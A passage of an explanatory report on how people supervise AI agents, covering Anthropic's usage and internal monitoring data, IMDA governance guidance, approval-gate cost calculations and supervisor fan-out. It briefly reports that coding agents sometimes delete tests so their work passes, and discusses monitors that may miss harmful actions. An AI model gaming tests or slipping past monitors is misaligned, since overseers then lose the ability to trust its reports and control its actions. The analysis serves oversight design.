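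The rise in auto-approve is better evidence that people are moving away from direct intervention, though the reason is unclear. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may have wanted more independence from the start and taken a while to change the default. Approval fatigue is another possible reason. The data would look the same whether users turned approvals off because they were tired of clicking or because they had learned when Claude is reliable. Even among users with 750 sessions, more than half of sessions probably did not use full auto-approve.

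### What the interruptions mean

Users who auto-approve more also interrupt more, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". New users check each step beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, they are practising supervised autonomy as its advocates intend. But interruptions could also rise without people watching more closely.

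One reason interruptions rise is that users switch from approving each command to auto-approve. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs. With auto-approve on, she has to interrupt the agent instead. Suppose she used to refuse four bad commands a week and now catches three of them midway. Her weekly interruptions have risen from zero to three, and one more mistake gets through.

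A rough calculation suggests that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns and that people interrupt at one fixed rate when approving steps and another when auto-approving. For a rise in auto-approve from 20% to 40% of sessions to lift the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's post gives only a combined interruption rate, so readers cannot compare the two modes directly.

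Longer turns also give people more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns only about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic does not report turn length by experience in its main results, but in a later study it found that a prompt from an expert set off more than twice as many actions as one from a novice. Expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but a difference of that size in turn length would explain the whole increase.

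The experienced users may also differ from the new ones in ways other than experience. The data on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. The users with 10 sessions include people who tried Claude Code and disliked it, but those with 750 do not. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to separate the effects of learning from this selection. It does acknowledge that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

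Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, users had received enough help in 7%, and they wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%. These categories don't cover every interruption, but they suggest that the rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% doesn't necessarily mean people caught more errors.

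Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats the fall as a sign that Claude needed less help, and the rise among outside users as a sign that people were watching. Both readings may be correct, since one figure follows a company over time and the other compares users with different amounts of experience. They also show that the number of interventions alone cannot distinguish good supervision from poor supervision. That would require counting the mistakes people miss in each mode, as the experiment with deliberate errors in budgets and job descriptions did for managers.

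Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". That may well be right, but the study did not measure harm under either step-by-step approval or supervised autonomy, and Anthropic sells the product that such rules would slow down.

### When Claude stops by itself

Claude Code can also end a turn early by stopping to ask for clarification. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, it did this more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. Anthropic sees these stops as an important kind of oversight, and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

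Claude stopped for a range of reasons, not only uncertainty. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. The stops for missing credentials or access provide little evidence about judgement, because an agent without a password has to stop regardless of how it rates its own abilities.

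Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. The study also cannot count the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. As with Cognizant's confidence scores, these stops never alert a person to mistakes the agent makes confidently, so they can add to human supervision but are a poor substitute for it.

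### Agents that other companies build

In agents that other companies build with Claude through the API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement. On complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the figure was 67%. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

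Both percentages are upper limits. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving nobody. But it sometimes identified a person where there was none, for instance because the agent was analysing a message that somebody had written. The classifications can also miss human involvement, since a customer may have staff who review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

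In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but this figure does not show how many tasks include an irreversible step. The refund agent might make 20 tool calls to settle one claim, most of them to read records and check the policy, and only one to send the money. Only 5% of its actions would be irreversible, but every refund would include one. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to work with many small steps, especially programming, in which an agent may edit the same files repeatedly.

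Claude also scored each action for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an agent that spends money unattended. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades. It also suspects many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. Nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering. No other field, including customer service and finance, accounted for more than a few percent.

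### Who decides what to do and how to do it

Approval is a narrow measure of control, because a programmer can approve 50 commands without choosing any of them, or specify the whole design beforehand and approve none. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions settle the goal, the approach and when the work is finished, while execution decisions cover details such as which files to edit and which commands to run.

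On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions by Claude, occasionally more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The share of work that an agent produces is a poor guide to who is directing that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. It also compares Claude's progress to a career at the company, in which new staff fix faults that others have described, more experienced staff investigate problems in their own way, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Claude could write nearly all of an organisation's code while people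 still decide which problems are worth working on.

Planning can also pass to the agent without anyone deciding that it should. Users in the sample still left about 30% of planning decisions to Claude, including decisions about what counts as done. If the refund agent decides when a claim is settled, its manager has handed over part of the refund policy as well as the routine work.

Users' expertise made a considerable difference. Claude rated how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task, rather than programming in general, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and spots the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

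| Outcome by the user's rated expertise | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 (expert) |
| Claude's output per prompt | about 600 words | about 3,200 words (expert) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
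| Troubled sessions that users abandoned | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone else) |

A session counted as a "verified" success only if the classifier judged it successful and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task or the user's explicit confirmation. The success rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users in the same broad occupational group. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery. A coding background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

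These results suggest that people who understand the work can hand over more of it at once and recover more often when it goes wrong. However, part of this link may come from how expertise and success were rated. The expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, and on what the user asks it to verify. The success rating comes from the same transcript, so a user may look more or less expert depending on how well the session goes. Controlling for the kind and value of the task does not remove this problem. A stronger test would measure people's knowledge before they began.

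Over the seven months, fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a running system may reach customers before anyone catches it, whereas a draft program can be tested first. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges prompts with Claude as it works, and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure for planning therefore covers only sessions in which a person took part, where one would expect people to have the most influence.

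### The laboratories' figures on their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI use agents heavily in developing AI, and both published figures on this in September 2026. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, and at what level of independence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The levels come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and proposes a scale for rating each one.

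| Level | What AI contributes | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, ideas or polishing of text | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Meaningful improvements to parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the calls and puts the pieces together |
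| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was at level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured, so at least 64% of the work must have been at level 3, where people still direct it closely.

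At level 4, a person still approves the final output but no longer approves every step, so "leads" describes supervised autonomy. Some reporting lost this distinction. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could leave the impression that no person supervised a quarter of the work.

The speed of the rise also needs careful interpretation, because the index counts how much work has crossed a threshold on a scale with only six steps. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have brought them all to that level by August. Anthropic graded work it had done itself, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The boundary between collaborating and leading depends on how closely a person directs the work, which Slack messages may not record well.

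The company also described how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to people, though the researchers who set the agents to work may also read some of the others. The figures Raj reports do not include how many harmful actions the monitors missed, so the low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitor lets them through.

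OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once.

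OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Its definition of an intern includes tasks that last several days and are done "under human direction", and these probably needed at least as much help.

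The intervention figure covers only successful tasks. It does not distinguish interventions that rescued the work from small clarifications, and nearly half of these tasks may have succeeded without any intervention. OpenAI's data agree with Anthropic's on one point, however: high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. OpenAI states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

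Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found that, by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Business Today also reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) instead reports that this waiting accounts for around 80% of session delays, which is a much weaker claim because the delays might be short. If Business Today's version is right and the agents' hours include the waiting, six hours of agent time would contain little more than one hour of work.

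### Checks from outside

Figures like these are hard to verify. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Surveys of the companies' staff are also limited as evidence. In one survey by Anthropic, most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work to Claude. METR (2026) reviewed a different survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

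METR later gained much closer access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and that they estimated the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees had put the effect of the latest model on their own work at up to 12 times. People's speed at their own tasks differs from a company's rate of progress, but the gap between these estimates is a reason to be careful with self-reports.

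According to Diario Popular, METR found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. This fits an index that places most work at level 3, although METR was studying the pace of development and its estimate does not confirm the 26%. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report, and it took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but said the redactions were needed to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

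Usage data from other sources are scarcer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub, where programmers store and review code. This makes it possible to compare how closely people supervise an agent with the outcome of the work. But the dataset is proprietary, and the agent is again Claude Code.

Software is also unusually well suited to monitoring, because people can run, test and compare versions of a program before releasing it. Anthropic expects that the move from approving steps to monitoring may be slower or take a different form where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it. It names law, medicine and finance as fields where checking may take significant effort.

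## How an agent is given authority and how that authority grows

Usage records show how much freedom people give agents, but a company still has to decide how much to give its own. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, much as Feng and colleagues separate agency from autonomy. A company can limit either one.

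### Setting the limits

The first step is to state the outcome. If the refund shop tells its agent to close complaints quickly, the agent can succeed by refunding everyone. A better instruction is to pay valid claims, refuse invalid ones and answer every customer within a day, because a person can check a sample of cases against each part of it. The measure of success should also be outside the agent's control. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, an internal guide from a company that sells a software development platform, tells engineers to write a failing test before giving an agent a task, so that the test defines when the work is done. It also recommends an automatic check on the number of tests, because agents sometimes delete tests to pass.

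The shop next lists every action the agent could take, how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email to someone outside the company. It also warns that a change to a record may be hard to reverse once it has led to a contract or a sale. Even an agent that only reads data can do permanent harm, because a company can't recall personal data that its agent has leaked.

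One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its own IT requests before it let an agent handle them. It scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

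Dayos also lets the agent handle access requests without an engineer because it considers such actions fully reversible. An administrator can quickly withdraw access, but can't take back whatever the user copied in the meantime. Dayos also bars the agent from making any "permission modifications", yet granting access usually changes somebody's permissions. A company that copied the scheme would need to specify more precisely which access changes the agent may make.

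The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as the manager, it can do everything she can, and the records won't show which of them paid a refund. IMDA recommends a unique identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a central register of all agents. Permissions should cover only what the task requires and normally expire after a set time or session. The records should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular person. GitLab's *Relevance.ai* makes a similar distinction between the company's own tools, some of which are agents that act as the company, under their own identity, while others act on behalf of a specific employee. When a person instructs an agent, GitLab (2026) wants both to pass the access check.

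IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. This is difficult to apply to a shared agent, whose users may have different permissions, and IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle such cases well. A company can at least test whether its limits work. At City Developments, a Singapore property company, the consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in under restricted accounts and asked the company's agent indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. It then compared the answers with those authorised users received.

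The shop can now decide which actions the agent may take alone, which it may take within a limit, which require a person's consent, and which it may never take. The table shows one possible result.

| Action | Possible loss | Can the shop undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order behind a claim | A leak of one customer's data | No | Alone |
| Refund up to $100 on a recent order | $100 | Sometimes | Within a daily total of $2,000 |
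| Refund a larger sum or an older order | The price of the order | Sometimes | After consent |
| Refuse a claim | The customer | Only if somebody notices in time | Alone, but a person checks a sample |
| Change the returns policy | Every refund that follows | Not once the money has gone | Never |
| Delete payment records | The evidence of what happened | No | Never |

The shop needs the daily total because a limit on each payment does not restrict the number of payments. Without the daily total, 500 wrong refunds of $100 would cost $50,000. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a similar ceiling to its payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expenses and a maximum for the whole bank transfer, set at base salary plus a margin.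 Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The ceiling limits the damage from a mistake but does not make mistakes less likely, since a wrong payment to one employee could still fit under the maximum.

Such limits are reliable only if the agent cannot ignore them. IMDA prefers blocking an agent's access to a tool over instructing the agent in a prompt not to call it. GitLab applies this idea to its own agents in a beta feature with three settings: a tool can run without approval, run only after a person approves, or be hidden from the agent. By default, tools that write or delete data need approval, while tools that read it do not. A project's owners can tighten the rules of its group but not loosen them. Before this feature, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones.

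Consent can also expire. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command, a direct instruction to the computer, can be permanent for a project or command. This seems backwards, since a shell command can do more damage than an edit. But CodeBuddy also monitors for suspicious commands and can require new consent for one, even if it resembles a command the user has already allowed.

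An escalation trigger should specify the condition, who receives the case, how long that person has to answer and what happens if they don't. In the refund shop, a claim above $100 might go to the clerk, who has one working day to answer, and the agent pays nothing until she decides. IMDA similarly advises companies to deny an action by default when no approval policy covers it or the supervisor is unreachable. Other conditions might be repeated tool failures, a customer's request to speak to a person, or unusual behaviour by the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

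Some escalations depend on the agent's own uncertainty. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) gives the example of an agent filing travel expenses. The company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to look up the expense policy. Anthropic considers it an unsolved problem how to balance stopping too often against stopping too rarely. The shop also needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement, to catch mistakes the agent makes confidently.

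The last step is to log what happens. Each entry should show the action, the request behind it, the permission the agent used, anyone who consented, and the version of the model and its instructions. The log should include blocked attempts, which can reveal a fault before it causes harm. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. It also cautions that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the log should include both the agent's explanation and the evidence it used.

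### When an approval gate is worth its cost

The $100 limit in the refund shop was arbitrary, but a simple calculation can suggest where a gate belongs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, L the loss she prevents by catching it and c the cost of review and delay for each case. Without a gate, the expected loss per case is p × L. With a gate, some errors still get past the reviewer, so the company expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L and also pays c. The gate is worth having when

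p × d × L > c, or equivalently L > c ÷ (p × d).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a British company's agent pays suppliers' invoices. One payment in 100 is wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each review costs £4. On average, review saves more than it costs only if a wrong payment would lose the company more than about £667. If the reviewer catches only 20%, perhaps because she has grown less attentive after hundreds of harmless requests, that threshold rises to £2,000. Poor reviewing is therefore a reason to stop reviewing small payments, but large payments then need another safeguard because the reviewer misses four out of five wrong ones.

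The threshold also depends on the type of case. If 5% of payments to new suppliers are wrong, a gate for new suppliers is worth its cost for payments above about £133. Reversibility matters too, because L includes only the loss the company could not recover later. If the company could find every wrong payment afterwards and recover 90% of the money, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would be worth the cost only for payments above about £6,667.

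Anthropic observes that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do grows with agents' capabilities and access. In the formula, the higher damage (L) can offset the lower likelihood of failure (p), so a more capable agent does not necessarily need fewer gates. Some products also replace routine human consent with an automated check, which lowers c but adds the check's own errors.

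The calculation assumes that p, d and c are known and constant for each type of case, and that a mistake costs nothing more once the reviewer catches it. It also assumes that she never blocks a correct payment. If she blocked 1% of correct payments, and each wrong block cost £50 to sort out, the threshold would rise from £667 to about £749.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats each case separately, although agents repeat their mistakes. A clerk who notices that an agent misread a policy in one refund may prevent hundreds of similar errors. Some review of small refunds is therefore worthwhile, but checking a daily sample can reveal a repeated fault with much less work than requiring approval for every one.

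Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. One deletion of a company's data, as happened at PocketOS in 2026, may outweigh the savings from thousands of unreviewed actions. Nobody can estimate p well for something that has never happened before. Whatever the formula's result, a company should forbid actions that could cause such a loss or keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

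### What a clean record proves

The shop can estimate the agent's true error rate, p, from its record, which builds up without extra work while a clerk approves every refund. The chance that the agent handles n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 refunds without an error, the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. With one error in the 300, the bound would be about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 refunds without an error.

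Under the gate formula, a cautious company would keep a gate until this upper bound on p fell below c ÷ (d × L), which takes about 3 × d × L ÷ c clean cases. With the earlier figures of d = 60% and c = £4, that means about 300 cases when £667 is at stake and 4,500 when £10,000 is at stake. Most companies make far fewer large payments than small ones, so an agent may earn authority over routine invoices in weeks but never handle enough large ones to earn authority over them.

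The shop also knows only about errors somebody found. If the clerk catches 60% of errors, 300 refunds with no detected error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. If she catches 20%, the true rate could be as high as 5%. A clean record may come from a good agent or an inattentive clerk, and the shop can't tell which unless somebody else rechecks a sample.

The 300 refunds may also be less informative than 300 varied claims would be. If they all concern one faulty batch of headphones, they are almost one case repeated 300 times. If the agent escalated the difficult claims, its record covers mainly easy ones. A record of $40 refunds is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a $900 claim, which may require different documents and attract more determined fraud. Even the small claims may change, because customers can learn that the shop pays any claim up to $100 without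 human review.

For these reasons, an agent's authority should grow in small steps from the work where it has a track record. Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring data, describes an agent that at first only advises, then needs approval for each action, and later runs the same action automatically for a proven class of incident. Even then, people review exceptions and audit samples. The refund shop might raise the agent's limit for damaged headphones to $150 before letting it handle a new type of claim.

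GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government, widened access in stages, according to IMDA's case study. In October 2025 it gave its own developers two coding agents for use on lower-risk systems, without access to MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. During this stage it worked on central logging and a way to restrict connections to approved servers. By mid-2026 it was beginning to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow. The case study gives no error rate that the agents had to meet before GovTech widened access, so it is a better example of careful sequencing than of authority earned through measured performance.

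### When to review or withdraw authority

An error rate applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and cases. A new model may perform better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. A new tool can make errors more harmful. If the refund agent can now change delivery addresses too, its 300 error-free refunds provide almost no evidence about how it will handle address changes. A new type of case, such as an opened bottle of perfume, may require a judgement that headphone refunds never did.

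IMDA advises companies to decide which changes will trigger a review, such as model updates, modified tools, shifts in the business, worse performance and new regulation. The depth of the review should match the risk. Rewording a prompt may need only a light review, while updating the model or giving the agent more autonomy may need a full one. Even a light review should probably include some test cases, because a small change in wording can alter how an agent applies a policy. A company that uses a vendor's agent may not learn of a change unless its contract requires the vendor to announce it.

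After such a change, the shop can run the 300 past claims through the new version without letting it pay anyone, and have a person examine every decision that differs. If nobody tuned the new version on those claims and current claims are similar, a clean run is nearly as informative as 300 new cases.

The shop should also decide in advance what will reduce the agent's authority. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1%, and a person rechecks 50 random refunds each week. At that rate, three or more errors would appear by chance in only about 1.4% of weeks, so three errors are a reasonable trigger for bringing back the approval gate. If the true rate rose to 5%, there would be about a 46% chance of three or more errors each week, and the shop would probably notice within two or three weeks. A single error should be enough to bring back the gate if it is severe or shows that the agent has misread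 the policy.

The shop may need to withdraw only part of the agent's authority, for instance by restoring the gate for one product. IMDA suggests reviewing minor alerts on a schedule and halting the agent after more serious ones until a person has assessed them. After a catastrophic failure, a company may have to shut the agent down and use a fallback, which in the refund shop means staff who still know how to process a claim by hand.

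An agent's authority should also shrink when supervision does. If the accountable owner leaves, or nobody has time to read the weekly sample, the same $100 limit becomes riskier. Companies have good reason to withdraw authority faster than they grant it, because an unnecessary halt causes some delay and takes up a few hours of a clerk's time, whereas an agent that keeps running may repeat an error on every case.

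### How the published guidance compares

GitLab's *Working with agents* comes closest to the method described here. This short guide advises organisations to sort work by stakes and reversibility, keep a named person accountable and widen an agent's autonomy only as far as they can verify its work. GitLab's *Guiding Principles* similarly describe "earning autonomy through demonstrated reliability". McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* instead starts from whole workflows. In some, people lead and agents assist. In others, agents lead but rely on people for critical decisions. In fully agentic workflows, agents operate independently while people monitor their performance.

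| Guidance | What it sorts | What justifies wider authority | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Work, by stakes and reversibility | Results that people can verify | Practitioners' papers and internal examples |
| Anthropic | Single actions or a whole plan | The user's choice | Its own research on how people use Claude |
| IMDA | Uses and actions, by likelihood and impact of failure | Testing, gradual release and monitoring | Companies' case studies |
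| McKinsey | Workflows, by how far agents lead | The judgement of whoever trains or tunes the agent | Unnamed companies' results |

All four want people to keep control of consequential decisions, at least until an agent is ready for more autonomy. GitLab, IMDA and McKinsey also insist on clear human accountability. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies released joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). It recommends deploying agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

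The guides differ on what a person should approve. Anthropic lets users allow an action, require approval for it or block it, so an agent might read a calendar freely but need consent to send an invitation. For tasks with dozens of actions, it recommends Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before Claude begins. Anthropic finds that users usually prefer to exercise their judgement on the plan rather than on each action. But a plan to "pay the approved invoices" does not show that the agent will send one payment to the wrong account. IMDA also allows people to approve plans, but it recommends checkpoints before irreversible actions such as payments, and a company can combine these with plan approval.

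GitLab's playbook and McKinsey's article also differ on what makes an organisation ready. GitLab's playbook requires a team to reach a set standard in testing, automated checks, documentation and code review before its agents do more than suggest code. In McKinsey's article, the person who trains or tunes the agent decides when it can progress from "intern" to "supervisor", but the article gives no test for this promotion. The job titles are misleading because a good record on one type of task does not justify authority over others. The person who tuned the agent may also not judge it impartially.

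In workflows that people lead, McKinsey holds the user accountable for the agent's output and those who build or tune the agent accountable for its accuracy and guardrails. It expects these two lines of accountability to merge when agents lead. GitLab's approach is simpler because it asks for one named person to answer for the outcome, but that person may have no power to fix the agent.

IMDA's framework is the most thorough on identity, monitoring and changes to a system. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and the current version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

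None of the guides includes a controlled comparison of companies that did and didn't follow its advice. Anthropic acknowledges that developers test their agents by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. McKinsey reports that a grocery retailer's agents raised revenue by 5% to 10%, but this is not evidence about accountability. GitLab's playbook describes four engineers handling 259 merge requests (proposed code changes) in two weeks, more than six per engineer per working day, but does not report how many faults people found later. IMDA's case studies have the same gap. Dayos, for example, reports that its IT agent saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but not how many mistakes its biweekly audits found.

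## How many agents one person can supervise

Handling approval gates, escalated cases and samples of finished work takes time, which limits how many agents one person can supervise properly. Engineers faced the same problem with robots and drones long before companies had AI agents, and their simplest formula is still a useful starting point.

### Attention per agent

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed "fan-out" as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person must attend to the robot before she can leave it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking, which is hard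 to time. The formula is

number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a programmer's coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her attention. While it works, she can attend to four other agents for 5 minutes each, so she can run 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. This assumes that the agents need her at evenly spaced times and that she does nothing else.

A person can supervise more agents without getting more done. Each run takes 5 minutes of the programmer's attention however fast the agent is, so she can complete at most 12 runs an hour. If a new model did the same work in 10 minutes, the formula would give three agents instead of five, and she would still complete 12 runs an hour. Olsen and Goodrich note that, conversely, a designer can increase a robot's neglect time simply by slowing it down. A company that wants more from each supervisor therefore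 has to reduce the attention each task needs or get more work out of each run.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think working out the situation after each switch probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. If each additional agent added half a minute to each of the programmer's interactions, because she had more to keep in mind, an interaction would take 7 minutes with five agents, and by the formula she could manage fewer than four. With four agents, an interaction would take 6.5 minutes, and she could manage about four.

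Software can choose which agent the supervisor looks at next, but a poor choice wastes her attention. An urgent problem may wait if the software shows her each agent in turn, and the software may misjudge which agents need her most if it ranks them. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so that in a windstorm he sees only trees waving in the car park.

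Olsen and Goodrich found that users who trust a robot less intervene sooner. If a company measures neglect time by how long people actually leave their agents alone, a nervous supervisor will therefore appear to have less capacity than a careless one. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, later restated the formula in terms of how long a robot stays active. A more direct way to measure capacity, which Olsen and Goodrich also describe, is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. For office agents, performance would have to include the mistakes that people catch as well as the amount of work finished.

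### When agents have to wait

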